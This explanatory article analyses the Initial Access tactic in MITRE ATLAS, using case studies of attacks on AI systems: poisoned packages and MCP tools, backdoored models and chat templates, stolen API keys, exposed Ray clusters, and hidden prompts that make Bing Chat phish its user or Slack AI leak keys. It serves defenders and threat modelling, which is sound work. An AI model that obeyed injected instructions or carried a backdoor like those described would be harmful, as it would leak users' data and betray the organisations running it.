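# The Initial Access tactic in MITRE ATLAS: how attackers first get into AI systems

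## What ATLAS counts as initial access, and how it maps to ATT&CK

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is a public catalogue of attacks on systems that use artificial intelligence. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, began the collection in October 2020 and modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on computer systems in general. The Initial Access tactic in ATLAS covers how an attacker first gets in, for instance with a stolen password or through a tampered model.

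Security teams use both catalogues to describe attacks in shared terms and to rehearse them. MITRE (2026) calls ATT&CK a "common language" for defenders, "grounded in real-world observations". Rehearsals for AI systems are newer. In May, MITRE (2026) reported on scripts that let defenders re-enact attacks on their own AI systems. The initial scenarios included prompt injection against organisations' chatbots, in which text makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions.

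### How the catalogues work

ATLAS and ATT&CK both group attack techniques by tactic, the goal an attacker pursues at one stage, such as getting in or stealing data. A technique is a way of reaching that goal, and some techniques are divided into sub-techniques. In ATLAS, AML.TA0004 is a tactic, AML.T0010 is a technique and AML.T0010.003 is one of its sub-techniques. ATT&CK codes use the same format without the AML prefix, but the same number can refer to different things. AML.TA0004 is Initial Access in ATLAS, while TA0004 in ATT&CK is Privilege Escalation, which means gaining higher permissions. Initial Access in ATT&CK is TA0001.

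The July 2026 edition of the ATLAS data file (MITRE, 2026) contains 16 tactics and about a hundred techniques. Fourteen of the tactics link to an ATT&CK tactic. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training a copy of the target model to practise on.

The July ATLAS file also contains 68 case studies. Each one breaks a single attack into steps, and MITRE tags every step with a technique and a tactic. A case study is either an incident, meaning a real attack, or an exercise, in which researchers attack a system to show that the attack works.

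In case study AML.CS0010, a typical exercise, a red team (security staff who play the attacker) researched a target model and then used a valid account to enter the network. MITRE tags the entry with the technique Valid Accounts and the tactic Initial Access. The team found the model file and the training data, copied them out, and used the copied model offline to craft inputs that the model would misjudge. They then sent these inputs to the live model through an exposed API (an interface through which programs send it requests), and the model misjudged them. MITRE tags the use of the API as AI Model Access.

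ATT&CK rests on observed attacks, whereas ATLAS also takes in techniques that only researchers have tried. Since September 2025 a maturity label on each technique has shown the difference. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) define maturity as "the level of evidence behind the technique's use", with three values:

- **Feasible:** researchers have made the technique work in "a research or academic setting".
- **Demonstrated:** a red team or other researchers have made it work against a realistic AI system.
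- **Realized:** a real attacker has used it in an incident against an AI system.

A technique's label reflects the strongest evidence for it, not how often attackers use it, and some of its sub-techniques can have weaker evidence. MITRE rates AI Supply Chain Compromise, one of the entry techniques, as Realized, along with four of its six sub-techniques. But it rates tampering with a container registry (a store of packaged software ready to run) as only Demonstrated, and tampering with hardware as only Feasible. The case studies are consistent with these ratings. Only one, by researchers at the security company Trend Micro, includes entry through a container registry, and none includes entry through hardware.

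### The tactic, and how it differs from AI Model Access

MITRE defines Initial Access as the tactic in which "the adversary is trying to gain access to the AI system." Its techniques are the ways an attacker can gain an "initial foothold within the system". The system may be a network, a mobile device or an edge device such as a sensor platform, and its AI may run on the device or in the cloud.

ATT&CK's definition is nearly the same, except that the attacker wants a foothold in a "network" rather than a "system". ATLAS's term is much broader. Suppose an attacker emails a document to a company whose AI assistant searches the staff's mail. The attacker has no password and no program running on any company machine. Under ATLAS, the email can still count as entry when it arrives, because text the attacker wrote is now where the assistant will read it. MITRE classifies prompt injection, when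 the model follows instructions in the text, under a later tactic, Execution.

Initial Access is the third tactic in the ATLAS matrix, after Reconnaissance (gathering information about the target) and Resource Development (preparing accounts, servers and tools). The fourth is AI Model Access (AML.TA0000), which readers easily confuse with Initial Access.

AI Model Access covers any way of reaching a model, from complete knowledge of its internals to control over the physical scene that its cameras record. MITRE's definition explicitly includes models open to the public and models that people reach indirectly through a product that uses AI. Someone who types a question into a company's public chatbot therefore has model access without having broken into anything or gained a foothold.

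Several case studies consist of little more than this. In AML.CS0011, a red team sent images to a publicly available model and kept altering them, too slightly for the eye to notice, until the model misclassified them. MITRE records no Initial Access step for this case, or for the campaigns in which, according to Anthropic, three Chinese AI companies sent its Claude models over 16 million queries through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and trained their own models on the answers. The companies broke Anthropic's rules, but they used the models through the same interface as any customer.

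An attack can also involve Initial Access without model access. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious software package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI. The package stole files from the machines of people who installed it. MITRE tags the installation as Initial Access, and the case study has no model access step because the attacker didn't need a model.

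The case study of Lena, a customer service chatbot run by the computer maker Lenovo, is the clearest example of a chatbot user crossing from AI Model Access into Initial Access. Researchers opened the public chat window, which MITRE tags as AI Model Access. They then got Lena to write a reply containing harmful web code, and Lenovo's system stored the reply in the chat history, where a human support worker would later open it. MITRE tags this step, which moved the researchers' code from the public side of the service to the staff's side, as Initial Access.

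MITRE does not apply this distinction consistently. In another exercise, Microsoft researchers ran their own code on the machine hosting an AI agent (a language model that can act through software tools) by typing a prompt into its ordinary chat interface. That is a foothold by any reading of the definition, yet the case study has no Initial Access step. The case study of a very similar exercise against MathGPT, an application that solved maths problems by writing and running code, does have one.

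### The seven techniques

The July 2026 file places seven techniques under Initial Access. The last column of the table gives the number of case-study steps tagged with both the technique and Initial Access. Steps that use a sub-technique count towards its parent.

| ID | Technique | What the attacker does | ATT&CK reference | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AML.T0010 | AI Supply Chain Compromise | Tampers with models, data, software, hardware or tools that the victim takes in | None | 18 |
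| AML.T0093 | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | Sends malicious instructions to a model through a channel open to outsiders, such as email | None | 13 |
| AML.T0012 | Valid Accounts | Logs in with an existing account or API key | T1078 | 7 |
| AML.T0049 | Exploit Public-Facing Application | Abuses a flaw or bad setting in a service that faces the internet | T1190 | 5 |
| AML.T0015 | Evade AI Model | Fools a model that guards the entrance, such as face recognition | None | 4 |
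| AML.T0078 | Drive-by Compromise | Plants an attack on a web page that the victim or the victim's AI agent visits | T1189 | 4 |
| AML.T0052 | Phishing | Deceives a person with a message | T1566 | 2 |

Fifty of the 68 case studies include Initial Access steps, for a total of 53 steps. Supply chain compromise and prompt infiltration account for 31 of them. Most of the recent evidence comes from researchers, so these counts don't show which techniques attackers use most. The 19 newest case studies contain 14 Initial Access steps, and only two of those come from incidents. One incident involved a malicious email tool for AI agents. In the other, a group known as Storm-2139 used exposed customer credentials to get into accounts on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. All five prompt infiltration steps among the 14 come from exercises.

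Four of the seven techniques also appear under other tactics. Valid Accounts appears under Privilege Escalation, Phishing under Lateral Movement (spreading from one part of a system to another), and Prompt Infiltration under Persistence (keeping a foothold). Evade AI Model appears under both Defense Evasion and Impact (doing damage). Only four of the 18 steps in the file that use Evade AI Model are tagged Initial Access.

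So whether an act counts as Initial Access depends on when it happens. The Russian hacking group APT28 took over an official email account and sent phishing messages from it. MITRE tags the use of the account as Initial Access and the phishing as Lateral Movement, since the group was already inside. In another case, attackers stealing computing power broke in through a flaw in Laravel, a framework for building websites, and found cloud credentials on the victims' systems. MITRE tags the break-in as Initial Access and the use of the credentials as Privilege Escalation.

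A step tagged Initial Access doesn't have to come first in an attack. A case study on Ray, software that spreads AI workloads over many machines, has two such steps. Attackers could first run code on Ray clusters that anyone on the internet could reach. Four steps later, they could use access tokens found there to replace the victim's models with malicious ones, which MITRE also tags as Initial Access. This is probably because the file lists supply chain compromise under no other tactic. The malicious models would also give attackers a way into the systems of anyone who downloads them.

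Eighteen case studies have no Initial Access step. Some describe attacks that needed no entry, like the altered images above, and at least one assumes that the attacker is already inside. In a few others, the tag seems to be missing by mistake. For example, in the case study on Clearview AI, a face recognition company, a researcher "gained initial access" to the company's private code by registering an account on a misconfigured server, but ATLAS tags that step as Resource Development.

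### What the ATT&CK references mean

Four of the seven techniques are ATT&CK techniques applied to AI targets. Valid Accounts, for example, changes little. Its ATLAS description opens in almost the same words as ATT&CK's and mainly adds that the credentials may be API keys for AI services. MITRE lists its platform as "Enterprise", the label for ordinary corporate systems, whereas the platforms for supply chain compromise are predictive, generative and agentic AI.

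An ATLAS technique can also differ more substantially from the ATT&CK technique it references. In ATT&CK, a drive-by compromise usually means that a web page delivers harmful code to a visitor's browser. In all four ATLAS entry steps with that name, a chatbot or AI agent reads a malicious page and takes in instructions written there, so the weakness is in the model.

The remaining three techniques, which account for 35 of the 53 steps, have no ATT&CK reference. A missing reference means only that MITRE has not recorded an equivalent, so it does not prove that these steps are new to security. In the same file, the ATLAS entry on acquiring internet domains has no reference, even though its description links to ATT&CK's page on the subject.

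Supply chain compromise is the clearest example because ATT&CK has a technique of nearly the same name, Supply Chain Compromise (T1195). The ATT&CK technique covers attackers who manipulate products, or how they are delivered, "prior to receipt by a final consumer". Its three sub-techniques cover software dependencies and development tools, the software supply chain, and hardware. ATLAS limits its version to the "unique portions of the AI supply chain" and divides it into hardware, AI software, data, models, container registries and AI agent tools.

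The two lists overlap on hardware and software. The malicious PyTorch component would fit ATT&CK's sub-technique for software dependencies, and AI software accounts for five of the 18 supply chain steps. ATLAS adds data and models. A poisoned dataset or an altered model can change how a system behaves without containing malicious code, a case ATT&CK's three headings don't cover. ATLAS also drops ATT&CK's condition that tampering happen before delivery. For example, an attacker can overwrite software already in the victim's own container registry, and an agent tool may run on the attacker's server without ever being delivered.

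Prompt infiltration and model evasion are more plausibly new, because both depend on how a model interprets its input. They account for 17 of the 53 steps.

The mapping will need updating because ATT&CK changes on its own schedule. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April describe how ATT&CK split its Defense Evasion tactic, but the July ATLAS file still has Defense Evasion as a single tactic, linked to the old ATT&CK one. Version 20 of ATT&CK came out in October and, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month, adds techniques focused on AI, which the July references could not take into account.

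ATT&CK also has entry routes that ATLAS leaves out. The ATT&CK list of December 2025 had eleven Initial Access techniques. ATLAS refers to four and has its own version of a fifth, supply chain compromise. MITRE describes the other six as follows:

- **Content Injection (T1659):** inserting malicious material into a victim's network traffic.
- **External Remote Services (T1133):** coming in through services meant for remote workers, such as VPNs.
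- **Hardware Additions (T1200):** physically connecting a device to the target's system or network.
- **Replication Through Removable Media (T1091):** carrying malware in on something like a USB stick.
- **Trusted Relationship (T1199):** going through another organisation that already has access to the victim.
- **Wi-Fi Networks (T1669):** connecting to the target's wireless network.

MITRE may have left these six techniques out because none of them depends on the target using AI, although the same is true of Valid Accounts, which ATLAS includes. All six would work against a company that trains or runs models. If an intruder reached a model's files through a contractor's VPN connection, ATT&CK would have a clear label for that first step, while ATLAS would have only an approximate one, Valid Accounts.

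## Compromised models, data, software and agent tools

In AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010), an attacker gets in through something the victim chose to use. Organisations rarely build an AI system from scratch. They download a model, train it further on public data, run it with open-source software and connect it to tools that strangers wrote. An attacker who tampers with one of these items can reach everyone who uses it. MITRE adds that the attacker sometimes needs "secondary access" to complete the attack. For example, a model with a hidden weakness may be of little use to an attacker who can't send it inputs.

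The six sub-techniques differ in what the victim takes in and in how soon the attack takes effect.

| Sub-technique | What the victim takes in | Why the victim trusts it | When the attack takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware (.000) | AI chips or embedded devices | It comes from an established supplier | When the device runs the victim's AI |
| AI Software (.001) | Frameworks, their dependencies, configuration files, notebooks | The name is familiar, or an installer picks it automatically | On installation, or when a program runs or reads it |
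| Data (.002) | Public datasets, or labels from outside contractors | Many others use the same source | After training, or at once if the data carries malware |
| Model (.003) | A trained model, often as a base for further training | The publisher's name and the download count | On loading, or later when the model answers |
| Container Registry (.004) | A software image from the victim's own store | The name and tag are the victim's own | When a person or an automated process runs the image |
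| AI Agent Tool (.005) | A program or remote service that an AI agent can call | It does a useful job and appears in a public directory | When the agent reads the tool's description, calls it or receives its reply |

The hardware entry is the least detailed of the six. Its two-sentence definition includes "disrupting" the hardware supply chain, although delaying a chip delivery doesn't give an attacker access to a system.

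Trend Micro researchers found over 8,000 private container registries exposed to the internet, and about 70% of them let outsiders write to them. The registries held over 1,000 different AI models that anyone could download without logging in. An attacker could replace an image in a writable registry and wait for the victim's systems to fetch it.

### One attack from start to finish

MITRE has separate techniques for the steps before and after a supply chain compromise. The theft of emails through a fake Postmark tool in 2025 shows how they fit together. Postmark is a service that sends email for businesses. It offers a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to AI agents, so that an agent can send messages through it. By ATLAS's definitions, the attack went as follows:

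1. **Publishing.** Someone unconnected with Postmark registered the name `postmark-mcp` on npm, a public registry of software packages, and published working copies of the real tool. Offering a poisoned item to the public is Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts (AML.T0115), under Resource Development. The early copies were harmless, so that label fits only the later release.
2. **Gaining trust.** The package reached over 1,000 downloads a week. Building up downloads, stars and a respectable history before an attack is AI Supply Chain Reputation Inflation (AML.T0111). MITRE rates this technique as only Demonstrated, so it apparently doesn't count Postmark as an example.
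3. **Turning malicious.** The attacker released an update that added a hidden recipient to every email. This is an AI Supply Chain Rug Pull (AML.T0109). MITRE files it under Defense Evasion because people tend to check a component most carefully before they first adopt it.
4. **Entry.** Users upgraded to the new version. This is the supply chain compromise itself, and the only Initial Access step in the sequence.
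5. **Running.** An agent used the tool to send an email, and the tool sent a blind copy to the attacker. This is User Execution (AML.T0011), under Execution.

The stages can be far apart in time. A company that installed the tool early had nothing malicious on its systems until it upgraded, and even then it lost nothing until it sent an email. Removing the package from npm would not have protected people who already had it, because the installed package would have kept sending blind copies of their emails.

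Older material may use a different code for the first stage. MITRE's *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool*, a page in its D3FEND catalogue of defences, uses AML.T0104. The July 2026 file replaces that code with a sub-technique of AML.T0115.

In the Postmark case, the language model requested an ordinary email, and the harm came from the tool's code. Attackers can also use a tool's description, which the agent reads. Researchers at Invariant Labs built a tool whose description instructed the agent to read files containing passwords and keys, and to include their contents when it called the tool. Such a description can affect an agent that never calls the tool, because many agents read the descriptions of all their connected tools together. A malicious tool may also put instructions in its replies, though MITRE rates that method as only Feasible. If a legitimate tool fetches a web page that someone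 else has poisoned, MITRE classifies the attack under other techniques, because nobody has tampered with the tool.

### Software

In December 2022, PyTorch's Linux pre-release version depended on a component called `torchtriton`. An attacker put a malicious package with the same name on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software, and Python's installer downloaded it instead of the real one. Anyone who used the installer to get the pre-release between 25 and 30 December could receive the malicious package without mistyping a name or choosing unfamiliar software. PyTorch responded by renaming the component and removing the dependency.

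Attackers can also take package names from language models. Chatbots sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register an invented name and wait for people to follow the advice. The security companies Vulcan Cyber and Lasso Security tested this idea. An empty package called `huggingface-cli`, a name that chatbots had made up, drew over 30,000 downloads without advertising. The count doesn't show how many of those downloads began with a chatbot's advice, or how many led to someone running the package.

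In both of these cases the attacker published a separate package. The attack on Amazon Q, Amazon's AI assistant for programmers, went through the official product:

- **13 July 2025:** A GitHub user called lkmanka58 used an access token with excessive permissions to add malicious code to the assistant's extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular program for writing software.
- **17 July:** Amazon released the code to users in version 1.84.0.
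- **23 July:** Amazon acknowledged the problem.
- **25 July:** By this date Amazon had withdrawn the release and published a clean one.

The added code was meant to start an AI agent on the user's machine, with instructions to delete the user's files and cloud resources. A syntax error stopped the code from running, and Amazon reported no damage to customers. ATLAS still classifies the case as an incident. It is strong evidence that an attacker can get code into a major company's release, but it doesn't show how well the agent would have followed its instructions.

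MITRE also counts configuration files as AI software. The AI security company Pillar Security hid instructions in the "rules files" that programmers share to configure AI coding assistants. The instructions used invisible characters, so a person reading the file would not see them, but the assistant would follow them and add flaws to the code it wrote. GitHub added a warning about hidden characters. The makers of Cursor, a coding assistant, replied that users were responsible for the risk.

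### Models with and without malicious code

With some file formats, loading a model can run code. Many models come as pickle files, a Python format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and Python carries them out when it loads the file, including any that an attacker has added.

In 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found malicious pickle files on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Loading one connected the user's machine to the attacker, who could then control the machine. The files were damaged, apparently on purpose, and Hugging Face's scanner missed them because it could only check files it could read to the end. The malicious code still worked because it ran before loading failed. Hugging Face removed the models and improved the scanner, though MITRE warns that other malicious pickle files may still get past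 it.

Such a file can reach people who asked for a model they already trusted. Hugging Face identifies models by author name and model name. If an author deletes their account, someone else can register the name and publish a different model at the same address. When a model moves to a new owner, Hugging Face redirects the old address to the new one, but the redirect fails if the old author's account is deleted and an attacker claims the name.

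Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, tested this attack against model catalogues in two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. The team published replacement models under abandoned names and ran its own code in the environments where the services deployed them. It also found reusable names in open-source programs, documentation and example notebooks, so a developer could be exposed without visiting Hugging Face. The attack depends on references that name a model without specifying its exact version.

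An altered model can do harm without malicious code because its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. In 2023, researchers at Mithril Security changed the weights of an open-source language model so that it got one fact wrong, then uploaded the result, PoisonGPT, to Hugging Face. Its accuracy in testing differed from the original's by 0.1%. A malware scanner cannot detect this kind of change, and one changed fact barely affects the score on a general accuracy test. The researchers did not measure how many people would have downloaded the model or believed it.

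Attackers can also backdoor a model without changing its weights. Most chat models come with a chat template, a small program that runs every time the model answers and arranges the conversation into the format the model expects. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered the templates in GGUF files, a popular format that packs a model's weights and template together. The altered templates checked the user's latest message for a trigger phrase. If the phrase was there, they inserted the attacker's instructions ahead of those from the organisation running the model. Otherwise, they produced exactly the same text as the original template.

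The researchers tested eighteen models from seven families, using the original and the altered template, each with and without the trigger. They asked 500 factual questions in each of the four combinations. With the original template and no trigger, the models answered 90% correctly on average. With the altered template and the trigger, they answered 15% correctly, and the wrong answers were fluent and plausible. Neither the altered template alone nor the trigger alone changed accuracy by more than about two percentage points on average. The attack also worked in four inference engines, the programs that run models, and results varied little among the three models tested on all four.

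Results with agents varied more. In a small trial, a shopping agent sent the buyer's card details to the researchers' server in all four runs with the trigger and in none of the three without it. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for attacks on agents, the attack succeeded 69% of the time with one model and 19% with another, Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B often focused on the user's task or reached its token limit before it finished reasoning. Fogel and colleagues don't regard this as a safety feature, because the model never refused the hidden instructions in the runs where the attack worked.

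Whether this counts as malicious code depends on the definition. The template is a program, but it only changes what the model reads, using features that ordinary templates need. An earlier flaw let templates run commands on the host machine, and fixing that flaw doesn't stop this attack. The altered files also passed all of Hugging Face's security scans. *BadTemplate* (2026), by a different team, describes the same weakness. MITRE's definition of unsafe AI artifacts now includes chat templates and doesn't require an attack to exploit a software vulnerability.

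### Two cases of poisoned data

The boundary of Initial Access is hardest to draw for data. In one incident, someone used a tool to produce many mutant versions of a piece of ransomware (malware that locks files until the victim pays). They uploaded these to VirusTotal, a platform where security companies share suspicious files. Many of the mutants would not run, but several companies began to classify them as the original ransomware, which corrupted the data their detection models relied on. MITRE tags the upload as Initial Access and the corruption as Persistence.

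The other case, which has no Initial Access step, is an exercise on large public datasets. Many of these datasets are lists of web addresses from which users must download the data themselves. Some of the websites have since closed, and their domain names are for sale. A buyer could put different content at the old addresses, and people training a model would then download that instead of what the dataset's compilers saw. The researchers examined ten popular datasets and found enough domains for sale to poison every one of them.

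One possible reason is that the VirusTotal mutants reached real victims, whereas the researchers only showed that an attack on the datasets was possible. But MITRE tags possible events elsewhere, such as the replacement of models in the Ray case. The timing is also odd. If entry happens when the victim takes in the poisoned item, uploading a file to VirusTotal is closer to publishing, and entry comes later, when a security company collects the file. By the same rule, buying a domain is Resource Development, and entry would come when someone downloads the changed data. Both cases would then need a later step for entry, which neither has.

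It is also unclear what foothold poisoned data gives an attacker. The person who uploaded the mutants influenced how security products labelled some files, but gained no foothold inside any company. The case meets MITRE's definition of the technique but fits its definition of Initial Access poorly.

### Mitigations and their gaps

MITRE links eleven mitigations to supply chain compromise or to one of its sub-techniques. Each leaves gaps.

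| Mitigation | Linked to | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Verify AI Artifacts | The whole technique, data | A file that was malicious from the start |
| AI Bill of Materials (a list of everything used to build the system) | The whole technique | A listed item that nobody yet knows is malicious |
| Generative AI Guardrails | The whole technique | Code that runs while a model is loading |
| AI Red Team | The whole technique, software, data, models, agent tools | Any weakness the exercise didn't try |
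| Code Signing | Software, models | Malicious code in the real publisher's release |
| Predictive AI Ensembles (using several different models) | Software, models | A flaw that all the models share |
| Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest | Data, models | Tampering before the item arrived |
| Sanitize Training Data | Data | Poisoned examples that look normal |
| Maintain AI Dataset Provenance | Data | Poison from a correctly recorded source |
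| Validate AI Model | Models | A backdoor whose trigger the testers don't guess |
| AI Model Distribution Methods (such as keeping models off users' devices) | Models | A model that was malicious before deployment |

Verifying an artifact means computing a checksum, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and comparing it with a trusted value. This would work well against the dataset attack if the people who compiled the dataset had recorded a checksum for each item when they first collected it, but it would also reject pages that their owners had innocently edited. It would not have helped anyone who downloaded PoisonGPT and checked it against a checksum from the same page, because the file was exactly what Mithril had uploaded. Signatures have a similar limit. The malicious Amazon Q extension did come from Amazon, so a valid signature would only have confirmed its origin.

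The list does not include scanning for malicious code, which MITRE links instead to publishing and running malicious items. That makes sense for pickle files, but scanning does little against altered weights.

Chat templates are easier to inspect than weights because they are readable text. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that compares a model's template with the official one and shows any additions. The tool works only if there is an official copy, and it also flags the many harmless changes that companies make. The researchers therefore suggest that sites like Hugging Face scan for the typical structure of a backdoor. Such a scan would have caught both poisoned files they considered, but they acknowledge that an attacker who expected it could disguise the code.

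Hardware and container registries have no specific mitigations, and agent tools have only red-teaming. The general measures help less with tools that run on someone else's server, because the owner can change the tool at any time and the user has no file to check. Postmark's users did have a file, so they could have stayed on a version they had inspected, though they would have missed later security fixes.

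## Stolen accounts, exposed services, phishing and fooled recognition systems

Attackers can get into an AI system without a tampered model or a malicious prompt by using a stolen key, finding an unprotected server, deceiving an employee or fooling a face scanner. These four routes account for 18 of the 53 Initial Access steps in ATLAS's case studies, and much of the activity in them is ordinary intrusion or fraud.

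### Valid Accounts

In Valid Accounts (AML.T0012), the attacker uses an existing account's password or API key. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request to identify the account. Companies that rent out large models usually accept requests from anywhere on the internet, so the attacker doesn't have to enter the customer's network. A program can't approve a login on a phone, so the key is generally enough on its own. Anyone who has it can use the model as the customer would, and the customer is billed for that use.

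Storm-2139, the group that got into accounts on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, sold access through a tool it built, de3u, which let users reach the models and get around their safeguards. The users made abusive images, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. The account holders lost money. MITRE tags the use of the account credentials as Initial Access and the sending of prompts as AI Model Access.

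Case study AML.CS0030, the break-in through Laravel, describes a similar scheme, often called LLMjacking. The attackers found cloud credentials that gave access to hosted language models. They used a program that tests keys in bulk and shows each account's balance and available models. They also checked whether the owner was recording prompts, since those records could have exposed them. They then set up a proxy, a server that passes requests along, through which they could sell access to other criminals. MITRE says such use could cost a victim thousands of dollars a day.

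In this case, the same act of using a stolen credential to reach a hosted model counts as Privilege Escalation. That makes sense if the victim's website and cloud account form one system. For the cloud account alone, the stolen credential gave initial access, as it did for Storm-2139.

Stealing and reselling access are familiar crimes, but AI makes a stolen account more valuable because large models are expensive to run and their output can itself be harmful. A stolen account may also let an attacker change a company's models or training data.

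Two exercises fit the definition of Valid Accounts only loosely. In one, a researcher created an ordinary account in a Slack workspace instead of taking over an existing one, then posted a message for Slack's AI assistant to find. When another user asked the assistant for an API key, it fetched the key from that user's private channels and put it into a link to the researcher's server. In the other, a victim gives a malicious notebook (a document containing runnable code) permission to open their Google Drive. MITRE tags this as Valid Accounts, although the attacker never logs in.

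MITRE links two mitigations to the technique:

- **Restricting stored models and training data to approved identities.** This limits what a stolen account exposes, but it does little against LLMjacking, where the attackers want to use a model rather than copy it.
- **Authenticating users of live AI services and monitoring their queries.** Authentication alone accepts a stolen key, so the monitoring matters more. Resold access may stand out because many strangers are suddenly using one account.

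Spending limits would also reduce the loss. ATLAS includes them, but links them to attacks that exhaust a service or run up its costs, not to Valid Accounts.

### Exploit Public-Facing Application

Exploit Public-Facing Application (AML.T0049) covers any weakness in an internet-facing computer or program, and its definition doesn't mention AI. The ShadowRay attacks (AML.CS0023) involved AI through the software they targeted and what the attackers could take from it.

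Ray, software for spreading AI workloads over many machines, has a Jobs API designed to run any code a user submits. The API doesn't check who submitted it, and Ray's default settings may leave the API open to the internet. An attacker only had to find an exposed cluster (a group of machines running Ray) and send it a job.

The security company Oligo found that attackers had been doing this for at least seven months. It estimated that the compromised machines themselves were worth nearly $1 billion. On the clusters, its researchers found programs mining cryptocurrency and connections that gave outsiders control. They also found several organisations' live AI workloads and keys for services such as OpenAI, Hugging Face and the payment company Stripe.

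Ray's maintainer, Anyscale, fixed four of five reported flaws but disputes the fifth, the missing authentication. It calls this a design decision, because it intends Ray to run only inside a safe network. According to Oligo, flaws with disputed status don't show up in static scans, so a company could scan its software and get no warning. The ATLAS technique covers design weaknesses as well as bugs, so it applies whichever side is right.

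In the case study's second Initial Access step, attackers "could" use stolen Hugging Face tokens to replace models. Oligo saw the tokens, but the case study describes the replacement only as a possibility. It is also unclear whose system the attacker would be entering. It can hardly be the cluster, which the attacker already controls. If it is the system of whoever later downloads the models, the case study doesn't describe what happens there. Its next and last step is the financial harm from stolen credentials and computing power.

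In another exercise, it is clearer which system the attacker entered. A researcher set up a fake Hugging Face organisation in a company's name, and employees joined it and uploaded private models. The researcher added malware to a model and put it back. MITRE tags the result as Initial Access and then describes the malware running when a user loads the model, so the system entered is that user's. Trend Micro's study of exposed container registries also has two Initial Access steps, and both concern the same company. The first is the download of the company's software images, and the second is their replacement with altered ones.

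This technique also overlaps with Prompt Infiltration. In AML.CS0052, researchers looked for applications built on software frameworks that could run code supplied by a user or written by a language model. They typed prompts into these applications, got their own code to run and took full control of the host machines. MITRE tags the entry step as Exploit Public-Facing Application. The attack on MathGPT worked in much the same way, but MITRE tags its entry step as Prompt Infiltration. The tags may differ because the researchers in AML.CS0052 began by finding flaws in the frameworks' code. Searching ATLAS for only one of these techniques would miss some attacks of this kind.

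MITRE links no mitigations to Exploit Public-Facing Application. Its closest recommendation is to require authentication for live AI services, but it links that to Active Scanning, the earlier search for targets. Ray's operators would have had to add authentication themselves or keep their clusters off the open internet.

### Phishing

MITRE defines phishing (AML.T0052) as "electronically delivered social engineering". The person deceived may have nothing to do with AI. An attacker who uses AI to write a message or imitate a voice is still attacking a person. Phishing becomes an attack on an AI system only if it gives the attacker access to one, such as when an engineer gives away the password to a model store.

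In the Bing Chat exercise (AML.CS0020), Kai Greshake of Saarland University hid instructions in a web page, in text too small to see, to make Microsoft's chatbot phish its user. The chatbot could read a user's open pages if the user allowed it. Once it had read this one, it started talking like a pirate and tried to get the user's name and other personal details, even if the user hadn't asked about the page. It also encouraged the user to click a link that would send those details to the attacker.

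MITRE tags the step in which the chatbot obeys the hidden text as Execution and the conversation that follows as Initial Access. This order looks wrong if the target is Bing Chat, because the attacker's text must reach the chatbot before it can have any effect. The order makes more sense if the target is the user, whom the attacker reaches through the chatbot. However, the user gives up information, which is not a foothold in any system, although an attacker could use it later for identity theft. In a similar exercise with ChatGPT, MITRE tags the step in which the chatbot reads the malicious page as Drive-by Compromise, under Initial Access, and the same tag would fit Bing Chat.

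The only other phishing step under Initial Access involves AI used for defense. Criminals blurred, cropped or otherwise altered the company logos on fake login pages, which fooled a model that looked for imitations of known brands. Other parts of the detection system still caught the pages. The step describes what the criminals could do if the whole system missed them.

Deepfake-Assisted Phishing (AML.T0052.001), which MITRE added in April 2026, covers fake voices, images and video of people the victim trusts. In one of its examples, criminals used a deepfake of the engineering firm Arup's chief financial officer in a video conference, a fraud that reportedly cost the firm $25 million. In another, criminals reportedly used a cloned voice to deceive a bank manager in Hong Kong in a $35 million fraud.

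Despite these losses, MITRE rates the sub-technique only Feasible, the label for methods that work in research. A likely reason is that none of ATLAS's case studies uses it. The higher ratings also refer to attacks on AI systems, whereas the Arup attack targeted employees. But that can't fully explain the rating, because the parent technique is rated Realized, and the phishing email from the hacking group APT28 was also aimed at people. The label is a poor guide to how much danger a company faces from deepfake calls.

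The Arup fraud also fits Initial Access badly, since persuading someone to transfer money doesn't require access to a system. MITRE's references include a better example, an attack that used a deepfake voice to compromise cloud services at the software company Retool.

The linked mitigations are user training and deepfake detection. For suspicious calls, MITRE recommends checking the request through another channel, such as a known phone number. This could work even against a perfect imitation, because it doesn't depend on noticing anything wrong with the voice or face. Neither mitigation fits the Bing Chat case well, because there was no fake voice or image to detect and the request came from an assistant the user had chosen to trust.

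### Evade AI Model

Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) means giving a model an input that produces a wrong output. This counts as initial access when the wrong output lets the attacker in. All four Initial Access steps that use this technique involve identity checks.

The largest loss was in Shanghai (AML.CS0004). Starting in 2018, two people bought personal details and high-quality face photos on a black market and registered accounts with the local government's tax system. They used software to turn the photos into videos with blinking eyes. An app on modified phones fed these videos to the face recognition service in place of the camera feed. Once the service accepted the false identities, the pair sent invoices through a shell company and collected $77 million. MITRE lists showing the videos to the service under AI Model Access and fooling it under Initial Access.

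In AML.CS0000, by contrast, researchers at Palo Alto Networks fooled a detector that looks for messages between malware on an infected machine and the attacker who controls it. They trained a stand-in model on about 33 million harmless and 27 million malicious packet headers, the labels that accompany data sent over a network. This model caught about 99% of malicious traffic. The researchers then removed fields from malicious headers and adjusted the results until the model classed them as harmless with more than 80% confidence. MITRE tags this as Defense Evasion. An attacker who needs to hide such traffic already has malware inside the network, so fooling the detector helps them stay there.

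Attacks on email filters are harder to classify. Researchers at Silent Break Security found that a filter made by Proofpoint left its scores in email headers. They trained a copy of the filter on those scores and used it to write malicious emails that the real one let through. MITRE tags this as Impact, meaning damage to the target. Initial Access would fit at least as well, because the filter controls which outside emails reach the inbox, and ATLAS treats the arrival of a malicious email as entry in several prompt infiltration cases.

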